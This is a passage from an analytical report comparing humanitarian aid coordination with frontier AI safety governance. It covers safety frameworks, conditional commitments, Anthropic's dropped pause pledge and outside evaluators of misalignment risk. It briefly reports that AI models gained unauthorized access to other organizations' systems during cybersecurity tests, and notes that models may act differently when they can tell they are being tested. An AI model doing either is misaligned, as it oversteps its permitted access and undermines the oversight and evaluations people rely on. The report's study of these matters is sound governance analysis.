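The Carnegie study argues that California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is more critical, objecting that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. If a company reports no incidents, the state cannot easily tell whether none occurred, the company failed to notice them or it withheld them.

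According to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the emergency office will publish anonymized summaries of the reports from 2027 onward. These will give the public a rough idea of how often serious incidents occur, but will not let anyone compare companies. They may also arrive too late to help other developers, who need technical details in time to fix the same flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange could provide those details, but the forum told a workshop in May 2026 that it was not involved in mandatory reporting. A developer may therefore have to report an incident separately to the state and to its peers.

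### Weaknesses in the internet's cryptography

Some information is dangerous to share because the recipients cannot protect themselves quickly. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, while testing unreleased models, that some cryptography used across the internet has mathematical weaknesses. In a joint statement published on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026), the companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

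Maintainers can usually patch a flaw in one program, but replacing the cryptography in millions of systems takes much longer. Anyone who learns how to exploit the weaknesses in the meantime could attack systems that have not yet changed. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several more years to move their own systems to new cryptography, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Skilled attackers learn even from a warning without details that the weaknesses are worth searching for.

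The companies therefore told the government what the weaknesses were, but told the public only that the weaknesses exist and which standards to adopt. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Sharing the methods with every member of the forum would have created more places to steal them from and done little for defenders, who can switch to the new standards without knowing how an attack works. But people in every country rely on this cryptography, and the statement mentions reports only to the US government.

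*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes months of private discussions before the announcement. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their work was advancing much faster than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause their work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. The NSA then issued a public warning sooner than the companies had expected.

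The officials' fear of theft is a reasonable argument for a pause, since each new result gives a thief more to take. The companies replied by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses independently, which supports this view because a third with comparable models could probably do the same. But if other countries' models are a year behind, secrecy would give defenders most of the time that Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need for their own systems. The case for a pause depends partly on how close others are to the same discoveries, and the companies have withheld the dates and methods that would help outsiders judge this.

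## Writing and adopting common standards

Two developers can receive the same warning about a dangerous capability, and one may delay its model while the other releases it. A common standard sets out in advance what both should do. Aid agencies began writing such standards a decade before the clusters existed, and AI developers began in 2023.

### Four kinds of standard

The word "standard" covers rules that ask very different things of an organization. The AI examples below are hypothetical.

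| Kind | Example in aid | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle** | Give aid according to need alone | Release a model only if its benefits outweigh its risks |
| **Process rule** | Ask people what they need before planning a project | Test every model for dangerous capabilities before release |
| **Measurable minimum** | 15 liters of water per person per day | Safeguards block 99% of a fixed set of dangerous requests |
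| **Certified standard** | An outside auditor confirms that a charity handles complaints properly | An outside auditor confirms that a developer ran its tests properly |

Organizations can easily agree on principles because principles rule out little. A process rule requires an organization to take particular steps but doesn't guarantee a good result. Anyone with the right instrument can check a measurable minimum, but the same number may not suit every place. Certification adds an outside check to any of these kinds of rule.

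### From a code of conduct to outside audits

In the summer of 1994, eight of the largest disaster response agencies agreed on ten principles, which the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) published as *The Code of Conduct* (1994). The code omits operational details, such as how to calculate food rations, and leaves each organization to enforce its own compliance. The IFRC keeps a public list of signatories but does not vet them or monitor their compliance, according to its *Code of Conduct registration*.

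Over four days that July, about 850,000 people fleeing Rwanda arrived in Goma, in what is now the DRC, and cholera broke out among them. Donors, UN bodies, the Red Cross and charities jointly oversaw an evaluation of the response. John Borton, who led its humanitarian study, recalled in Sphere's *20 years after Rwandan genocide* (2014) that most agencies had done good work, but that one charity had left patients unattended on drips and probably contributed to avoidable deaths. In October 1995 his team's draft report recommended an accreditation system for charities. After much discussion, the final report offered a choice between accreditation and self-regulation by networks of charities.

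By then, some of the largest charities were discussing standards of their own, and Borton thought the prospect of accreditation had spurred those talks. Peter Walker, a co-founder of what became the Sphere Project, told Sphere that the work had started before the evaluation. Both accounts can be true if the threat of outside control sped up work already under way.

Sphere started in 1997 and published a trial handbook in 1998 and a full edition in 2000. Its standards are general, and each has indicators that help show whether an agency has met it. For example, 15 liters of water per person per day is only a suggested indicator for the standard "enough water, fairly shared." *Cholera prevention and control in refugee settings* lists other indicators, including one water point for every 250 people, at most 500 meters away, with a wait of no more than 30 minutes. Critics at Groupe URD and Médecins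 Sans Frontières objected that every crisis is different and that such numbers could reduce aid to a technical exercise. Walker came to think the founders should have put more emphasis on adapting to local conditions.

The evidence behind the numbers is weaker than their precision suggests. *A Systematic Review of the Amount of Water per Person per Day* (De Buck, Borra and colleagues, 2015) notes that many humanitarian indicators rest on a consensus about good practice because research on their effects is often lacking. *Does the Humanitarian Sector Use Evidence-informed Standards?* (Frison, Smith and Blanchet, 2018) examined 159 indicators from the 2011 handbook. Only two were specific, measurable, attainable, relevant and time-bound, though 97 met the first four criteria. Published studies at least partly supported just 14, but the paper counted only quantitative research from crisis settings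 and so missed evidence from stable countries.

Even so, more than 70% of the 355 aid workers whom Frison and colleagues surveyed agreed that the handbook was useful for monitoring projects and likely to improve them. A common number helps agencies plan together even if it is partly a convention, but any error in it affects all of them.

Sphere could not keep incompetent agencies out. After Haiti's 2010 earthquake, Borton said, unqualified organizations flew in and set up programs just as others had in Goma. He also doubted that many agencies measured their work against the Sphere standards and published the results, since most donors did not ask them to.

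A later standard added outside checks. HAP International, People In Aid and the Sphere Project's *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (2014) set out nine commitments to people in crises, and CHS Alliance's *Putting crisis affected people first* (2024) announced a revised edition in March 2024. Since 2016, according to HERE's *CHS Verification Scheme Review*, organizations have had three ways to show how well they meet the commitments:

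- **Self-assessment:** The organization surveys its staff, partners and communities and reviews its own policies. The CHS Alliance, which manages the scheme, checks that it followed the process but does not evaluate the quality of the data.
- **Independent verification:** Outside auditors measure the organization's progress over a three-year cycle. It does not have to meet the whole standard yet.
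- **Certification:** Auditors confirm that the organization meets the standard and return every year. They can suspend or withdraw the certificate after a major failure.

CHS Alliance's *Accountability in Action* (2026) reports that 491 organizations had endorsed the standard by the end of 2025. Of the 194 that had completed some form of verification, 112 had assessed themselves, 35 had gone through independent verification and 47 held certificates. There were about a tenth as many certificates as endorsements. While revising the standard, the CHS Alliance acknowledged that some organizations found its 62 indicators too many.

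Donors give organizations a reason to accept the extra work. Twelve donors require or formally request use of the standard. Britain's foreign ministry shortens its checks on certified organizations, and Sweden's aid agency offers to pay up to 80% of its partners' certification costs. Organizations can also lose their certification. The Humanitarian Quality Assurance Initiative (HQAI), which carries out the audits, lists suspended and withdrawn certificates alongside valid ones in its *Audit Reports*.

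Evidence that the audits improve aid comes mostly from the organizations that run the scheme. The *HQAI & CHS Alliance Impact Study* (2024) used 89 audit reports on 43 organizations and self-assessments from 104. Audited organizations' scores rose from one audit to the next. HQAI's later *Improvement of audit scores* analyzed 12 organizations, whose scores rose by an average of 13% over three years. The score for handling complaints rose the most, by 22%, but only from 1.6 to about 2 on a scale of zero to four.

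Organizations may have improved because of the audits, because they were already trying to, or because they had learned what auditors look for. Neither analysis included a comparison group without audits, and the scores measure how an organization works, not whether people are healthier or safer. A more useful finding for AI is that organizations that assessed themselves generally scored higher than others did at their first outside audit. HQAI and CHS Alliance suggested that auditors may be stricter. They also warned that staff may overrate their own employer and that the two scoring methods differ slightly. AI developers mostly write and grade their own safety tests, so they probably overrate themselves too.

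### Local versions and no monitoring

The clusters agreed on concrete items such as food parcels and farmers' kits, and several also wrote local standards. Steets and colleagues found nutrition standards in Haiti, standards for mental health support in the occupied Palestinian territory, and a set route for referring survivors of gender-based violence to services in Uganda and Chad. Uganda also had rules on propagating cassava cuttings to avoid spreading plant disease. Clusters often worked on these standards with the government or asked it to endorse them, which made the standards more likely to outlast the emergency.

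Few clusters promoted global standards. The education cluster held workshops on them in several countries, and Myanmar's shelter cluster distributed shelter standards. Elsewhere, some members resisted the standards, most notably the one for the amount of water per person. They doubted that the figure was valid and feared that meeting it would cause tension with neighboring communities. For example, giving people in a camp 15 liters each can turn a nearby village against them if the villagers have less.

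Sphere's separation of standards from indicators could help AI deployers with a similar problem. A hospital that summarizes patient records and a shop with a customer chatbot could both accept the standard that someone notices and corrects harmful errors. For the hospital, the indicator might be that a clinician checks every summary. The shop could review a sample of conversations each week.

Steets and colleagues found no evidence that any cluster had a way to monitor whether its members followed the relevant standards. This was partly because lead agencies and coordinators did not see policing as their job and thought it would conflict with partnership. Their concern was reasonable, since members could leave and the lead agency needed their cooperation. But without monitoring, a cluster could agree on a standard and not know whether anyone used it. Having an outside auditor check compliance,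 as the Core Humanitarian Standard does, spares the coordinator this conflict.

### How AI safety policies converged

Anthropic published the first version of its frontier safety policy in September 2023, hoping to start a "race to the top". According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. The British government was also asking companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit that November, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

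At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East each committed to publishing a safety framework and defining thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments gave the companies a common process, but each company chose its own thresholds, so no minimum standard applied to all of them.

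Governments then wrote parts of this process into law, such as the duty to publish a policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes the companies' policies as a foundation for the EU's AI Act and the laws of California and New York. Developers can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the European and Californian rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older policy as the foundation for its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

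These rules affect what a policy covers more than how strict it is. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Three months later, the EU code included harmful manipulation among four risks that every signatory must assess. Under the code, signatories may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, but they write the criteria themselves. In California, a developer that materially changes its policy must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but the law does not stop it from weakening the policy.

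Few governments can check what the companies publish. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions and organization than in technical evaluation, verification and compliance. The assessment relied on public information, so it may have missed confidential arrangements. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call for coordinated verification so that outsiders can check, compare and track safety commitments over time.

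### Three policies on biological weapons

All three leading developers have a threshold for models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic last revised its policy in May 2026. OpenAI's policy dates from April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. Google DeepMind's threshold comes from its September 2025 framework.

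| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Meaningful help for novices with basic technical training in creating a known threat | Help for attackers with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm |
| **Test** | No fixed test; a reasoned case based on several kinds of evidence | Automated tests, then deeper study by experts | Early-warning tests with an alert before the threshold |
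| **Required safeguard** | Filters on requests and answers, access controls, attack testing and protection against theft | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release | A written case, before general release, that the risk is acceptable |
| **Who decides** | A responsible scaling officer approves; the board and a trust receive the risk report | An internal advisory group recommends; company leaders decide; a board committee oversees | Google's internal governance bodies |

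Anthropic and OpenAI describe nearly the same attacker, someone with basic training. Google DeepMind defines the attacker by resources instead, so its threshold more clearly includes a trained biologist who works alone with little money.

The tests and safeguards are harder to compare because the companies have no common test or pass mark. Anthropic admits that its own thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Anthropic therefore adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution in May 2025.

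The wording of the safeguards also leaves room for judgment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, supports the general direction of the safeguards against misuse but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Two companies could test equally capable models against nearly the same threshold, reach opposite conclusions, and both comply with their own policies.

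A measurable minimum would narrow this gap. For example, an outside body could keep 1,000 dangerous requests secret and require a model's safeguards to stop at least 990 of them. The number would be partly a convention, like the 15 liters, and companies might learn to pass the test without making their models safer. Anthropic found that fixed lists of controls were too rigid for future models, and now prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe. Sphere's approach allows for both, since developers could agree on a general standard, attach a number to it and revise the number as the evidence improves. They could do this through the planned industry standards body.

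### Promises that depend on rivals

Frontier safety policies contain two kinds of conditions. A developer may promise stricter safeguards if its model becomes dangerous enough, which depends only on its own model. It may also make a conditional commitment, which means it keeps a safeguard only as long as other developers do the same.

OpenAI added such a condition in April 2025. According to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

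A similar clause in Anthropic's earlier policy let the company lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without them. Mengesha considers this the right kind of mechanism because it is public and responds to what others do, but points out that it only relaxes commitments.

The case for these clauses is that one company's restraint achieves little if an equally dangerous model is already available elsewhere. If criminals can get help from a rival's unprotected model, the main effect of blocking the same requests is that the careful company loses customers. This argument is more convincing for help with a known weapon than for theft or loss of control, because in those cases a second unprotected model creates a new danger.

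### Anthropic drops its pause commitment

The original version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally.

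Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. The ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade others that a threshold had been reached. Governments had acted slowly and increasingly favored competitiveness. Some of the safeguards planned for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report's finding that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have kept its promise by defining the later levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

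Critics thought Anthropic was dropping a promise when it became inconvenient. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no developer's safety promises can be relied on. The change is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic agreed not to develop a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

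Anthropic is right that a promise to wait for impossible safeguards could mean stopping indefinitely. But it concedes that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it pauses while less careful rivals go ahead. It could have kept the promise for the levels it was able to meet and published what evidence about rivals would release it. The old clause already allowed an exception, but only if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic no longer needs to show that. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026), but others cannot plan around that as they could around a promise.

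OpenAI also began rewriting its policy as a model approached a threshold. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development. The rewrite became public 11 days after the announcement, which was also after the breach at Hugging Face. Revising rules when they first apply may be sensible, because a company learns most about them then, but that is also when it has the most to gain from weakening them.

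### How a clause can lower or raise standards

Suppose four developers have safeguards of different strengths, scored from 0 to 100. Each watches its closest competitor and may lower its own safeguards to 10 points above that competitor's. Then D, which has the weakest safeguards, releases a powerful model.

| Developer | Before | After, with no floor | After, with a floor of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
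| **A** | 90 | 70 | 85 |
| **B** | 80 | 60 | 75 |
| **C** | 70 | 50 | 65 |
| **D** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

C responds to D and drops to 50. B would have ignored D, because they share few customers, but B competes with C and drops to 60. A then responds to B. Every developer stays more protective than the rival it responded to, as OpenAI's clause requires, and each can argue that it added little to a risk that already existed. Together, the three careful developers have still given up 60 points. The same decline would follow if C had acted on a false rumor and D's safeguards were as strong as C's.

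A floor of 65 for every developer, whatever its rivals do, reduces the total loss to 15 points. The clause could also exclude rivals that had relaxed a safeguard in response to someone else, which would stop the decline at C. An independent evaluator should confirm what D did before anyone responds. Each exception should expire, perhaps after 90 days, because otherwise A, B and C would not have to return to their old levels if D improved.

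Conditions can work in the other direction too. Anthropic's new policy includes three:

1. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts only while it believes it has a significant lead.
2. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
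3. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

The third condition is the most likely to apply, because it needs only one good example. The first two don't cover the most likely situation, where Anthropic has close rivals and some of them are careless. Anthropic also decides for itself whether each condition holds, and admits it will often lack the information to be sure.

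If developers agree to adopt a standard only once others have, someone still has to go first. Suppose A will adopt a strict test whatever the others do, B will follow if one other developer has adopted it, C if two have, and D if three have. All four end up using the test. If A also waits for one other developer, nobody starts, even though all four would use the test if the others did. Anthropic's pause commitment was unconditional, like A's, so its removal matters for other developers too.

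Developers that no longer want to go first could sign a joint pledge that takes effect only once all of them have signed. This would remove the risk of being strict alone, which the earlier example of two developers illustrated. One holdout could block such a pledge, so it might instead take effect once three of the four developers have signed, if those three are willing to go ahead without the fourth. A law that sets minimum standards avoids the problem within its territory because it applies to every developer on the same day.

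## Holding independent organizations to account

Anthropic could give up its pause commitment because no one outside the company had the power to enforce it. According to Steets and colleagues, accountability requires a standard for judging an organization's actions, information about those actions, and a way to reward or punish them. If a charity promises to repair ten wells, that promise provides the standard. Others must also be able to find out how many of the wells work and penalize the charity if only three do.

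Information and punishment are of little use without each other. Suppose a weak safeguard saves a developer $20 million and outsiders have a 30% chance of discovering it. Discovery would have to cost the developer more than about $67 million for the expected loss to exceed the saving. If evaluators with better access raise the chance to 60%, that threshold falls to about $33 million. But if discovery costs the developer nothing, better access makes no difference to a company that considers only money.

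Organizations can answer to an official, to their peers or to the people their work affects. The designers of the clusters relied mainly on an official, the Humanitarian Coordinator.

### The Humanitarian Coordinator's weak position

In five of the six countries that Steets and colleagues studied, accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator was minimal. One reason was that a cluster coordinator reported to the head of the lead agency in that country, who reported to the country team. The agency heads often knew too little about the clusters to pass on anything useful, and they had little reason to volunteer that their own agency was leading a cluster badly. OCHA often collected the information instead, but it had no formal authority over cluster coordinators and depended on their cooperation.

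Many Humanitarian Coordinators also had little time to spend on the clusters. They often served as the UN's senior development official in the country as well, and some were deputy heads of a UN peacekeeping or political mission. Many lacked a strong humanitarian background and took little interest in how the clusters worked.

The DRC was the exception. OCHA's office there gave the Humanitarian Coordinator an unofficial assessment of the clusters twice a year, which let the Coordinator ask lead agencies directly to do their job. The evaluators considered this information essential. It may not have been enough on its own, because the DRC was also the only one of the six countries to receive a significant share of its aid through a common fund. Agencies have more reason to listen to an official who influences how such a fund spends its money.

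The most serious penalty for a lead agency would be losing its role. In 2007, Stoddard and colleagues found no case in which a poor performer had given up a lead role at the Humanitarian Coordinator's request. They did not expect this to change until agencies formally accepted their cluster duties. The penalty is also hard to use because another agency must have the staff, money and willingness to take over during an emergency. A smaller penalty, such as sharing the role for six months, would be more credible.

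### Peer review of funding proposals

Peer accountability worked better than accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator, although it was not a formal goal of the clusters. Members commented on one another's project proposals for joint appeals and common funds, which improved the projects and reduced duplication. UN agencies had to let charities examine their plans. In the DRC, organizations also presented their activities to one another, which Steets and colleagues found had helped prevent bad practices. In Haiti, cluster members demanded more commitment and better leadership from the lead agencies.

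The funding process gave clusters much of what they needed to hold organizations to account. A proposal put an organization's plans in writing, the reviewers knew the sector well enough to notice a bad plan, and a good proposal had a better chance of getting money. But a proposal doesn't show what later happens in the field. Clusters had no good way to follow up on agreed action points, and they did not want to police standards. Peer review also worked less well when the reviewers decided who got the money, as the trading of favors over the DRC's common fund had shown.

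The safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 are the closest AI equivalent. Each company had the expertise to judge the other's work, but also a commercial interest in the result. A harsh review could help it win customers, while a mild one might encourage its rival to be mild in return.

### People without a say

Lead agencies were supposed to make sure that people affected by a crisis could take part in planning and monitoring aid. Steets and colleagues found no example of a cluster promoting such participation among its members, and most clusters did not discuss their plans with the people affected. In Chad, the health cluster decided to move a health center from a camp for displaced people to a village, but did not tell the camp's residents.

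Those residents would have known sooner than any official whether the move had left patients without care. But they had no agreed standard to appeal to, and they could not withhold money from the agencies responsible. One of the few exceptions was in North Kivu, where the camp management cluster held meetings in different camps so that the residents' representatives could attend. The evaluators thought accountability to peers and to affected people mattered at least as much for the quality of aid as accountability to the Humanitarian Coordinator.

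### Repairs after 2011

The international response to the 2010 Haiti earthquake and Pakistan floods led to another reform. In December 2011, the heads of the IASC's member organizations agreed on the Transformative Agenda to strengthen leadership, coordination and accountability. In the largest emergencies, it temporarily gave the Humanitarian Coordinator more authority to set priorities when agencies could not agree.

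The IASC also introduced performance monitoring, in which a cluster's coordinator and members fill in questionnaires about how well the cluster carries out its main functions, then discuss the results and agree on improvements. This provides a standard and some information about performance, but the cluster is grading itself, and a poor grade carries no fixed penalty. For the largest emergencies, the IASC added evaluations of the whole international response by outside teams. These teams can be more critical, but they judge the agencies' collective work, so each agency can blame the others for a failure.

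It is hard to tell how much these reforms changed the behavior of lead agencies. In 2025 WHO still could not measure what the health cluster had achieved, and in 2026 WFP's evaluators were still urging the agency to treat coordination as a core duty of its staff. The agencies have gotten better at examining their coordination, but there is little sign that a manager who neglects it faces consequences.

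### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI developers have no Humanitarian Coordinator. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model just before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. The danger also depends on how the company monitors the model and responds to warnings, and models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. According to Apollo Research, the problem behind the Hugging Face breach arose much earlier in development, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it.

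In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman both promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Several companies, including Anthropic, also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the evaluators have company equipment and workspace, but that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

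OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research; METR; Transluce, which studies how AI systems behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies their internal workings.

| Evaluator | Scope | Redaction and delay | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Anthropic grants access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can require limited redactions but has no veto | METR publishes; Anthropic decides what to change |
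| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | The two agreed on four questions about whether models undermine human control | OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information or delay publication | Apollo publishes two reports; OpenAI decides what to change |
| **METR at OpenAI** | The two agreed on one large training run; METR sets priorities within it | Same | METR publishes; OpenAI decides what to change |
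| **Transluce at OpenAI** | The two agreed on a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests | Same | Transluce advises OpenAI and the public |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | The two agreed on monitoring and debugging training runs | Same | OpenAI's researchers use the findings; Goodfire publishes lessons |

Neither company has given its evaluators the power to stop or delay a model. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those regulators can order a bank to fix a problem. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not one, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the industry. METR has disclosed connections of a kind that might require an accountant to decline an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and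 it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

Gyges is right about authority, but an evaluator without it can still uncover problems. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company found a set that its search had missed, and then a fourth incident. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. The prospect of an outside review led Anthropic to look again before METR had examined the material.

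### Narrower access at OpenAI

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that covers only OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages.

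Apollo's team can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under a further condition quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find this in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

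The confirmation rule protects OpenAI against rumors, and the right to report a refusal makes the rule harder to abuse. The rule about unapproved employees is more damaging, because employees are unlikely to report a manager's mistake if the company must hear about it first. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and its choice of evaluators but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

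Money can also compromise evaluators, as it compromised charities that depended on lead agencies for contracts. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Yet Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that the company will pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. At OpenAI, Goodfire's main audience is the company's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to improve OpenAI's models.

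### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can do under weak terms. In August, Anthropic had published a 186-page report on the risks from its models. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the cybersecurity commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

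Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the case for the "low" rating. Their best guess was that the rating was correct, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The main reason for the rating therefore weakens as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay just as good.

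METR had no outside standard to apply in its review. Anthropic had chosen the rating and written the argument for it, so METR could judge whether the argument was convincing but not whether "low" was low enough. No agreed rule determines how much evidence a developer needs.

The reviewers also had limited information. They had been engaged before Anthropic announced employee-like access, and they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. That version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But they could not look for problems that Anthropic had missed or had omitted from both versions.

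Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks before publication. Even an unused veto makes the wider record less reliable. Suppose evaluators write ten reviews on these terms, five of them critical, and companies block three of the critical ones. Readers then see seven reviews, only two of them critical, and cannot know about the three that were blocked.

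METR could punish Anthropic by publishing its criticism, but could not make the company change its rating or improve its monitoring. An earlier review shows that criticism can at least correct a company's account of itself. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk from models that automate research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Similarly, peer review comments in the clusters improved proposals but did not show what organizations did afterwards.

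### More access, more redactions

The next reviews drew on much more information. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

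This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would be useful to any rival. But readers now have to trust METR's judgment where they might otherwise have checked its reasoning. METR was able to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The October review contained no redactions, but it drew on only one document, and evaluators who see more will usually have more to withhold.

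METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two organizations disagreed about whether the warning applied even though a standard and good information both existed. Anthropic had the final say because no one else had the authority to settle the question.

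A government institute does not compete with Anthropic, so it could receive the evidence that METR had to leave out. OCHA's assessments in the DRC helped because they reached an official who could act on them. The institute would also need to be able to act on the evidence it receives, with the power to demand a public answer when the evaluator and the developer disagree about a threshold. It would need strong protection for trade secrets too, or companies would start to withhold evidence from the evaluators as well.

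### Publicity as a penalty

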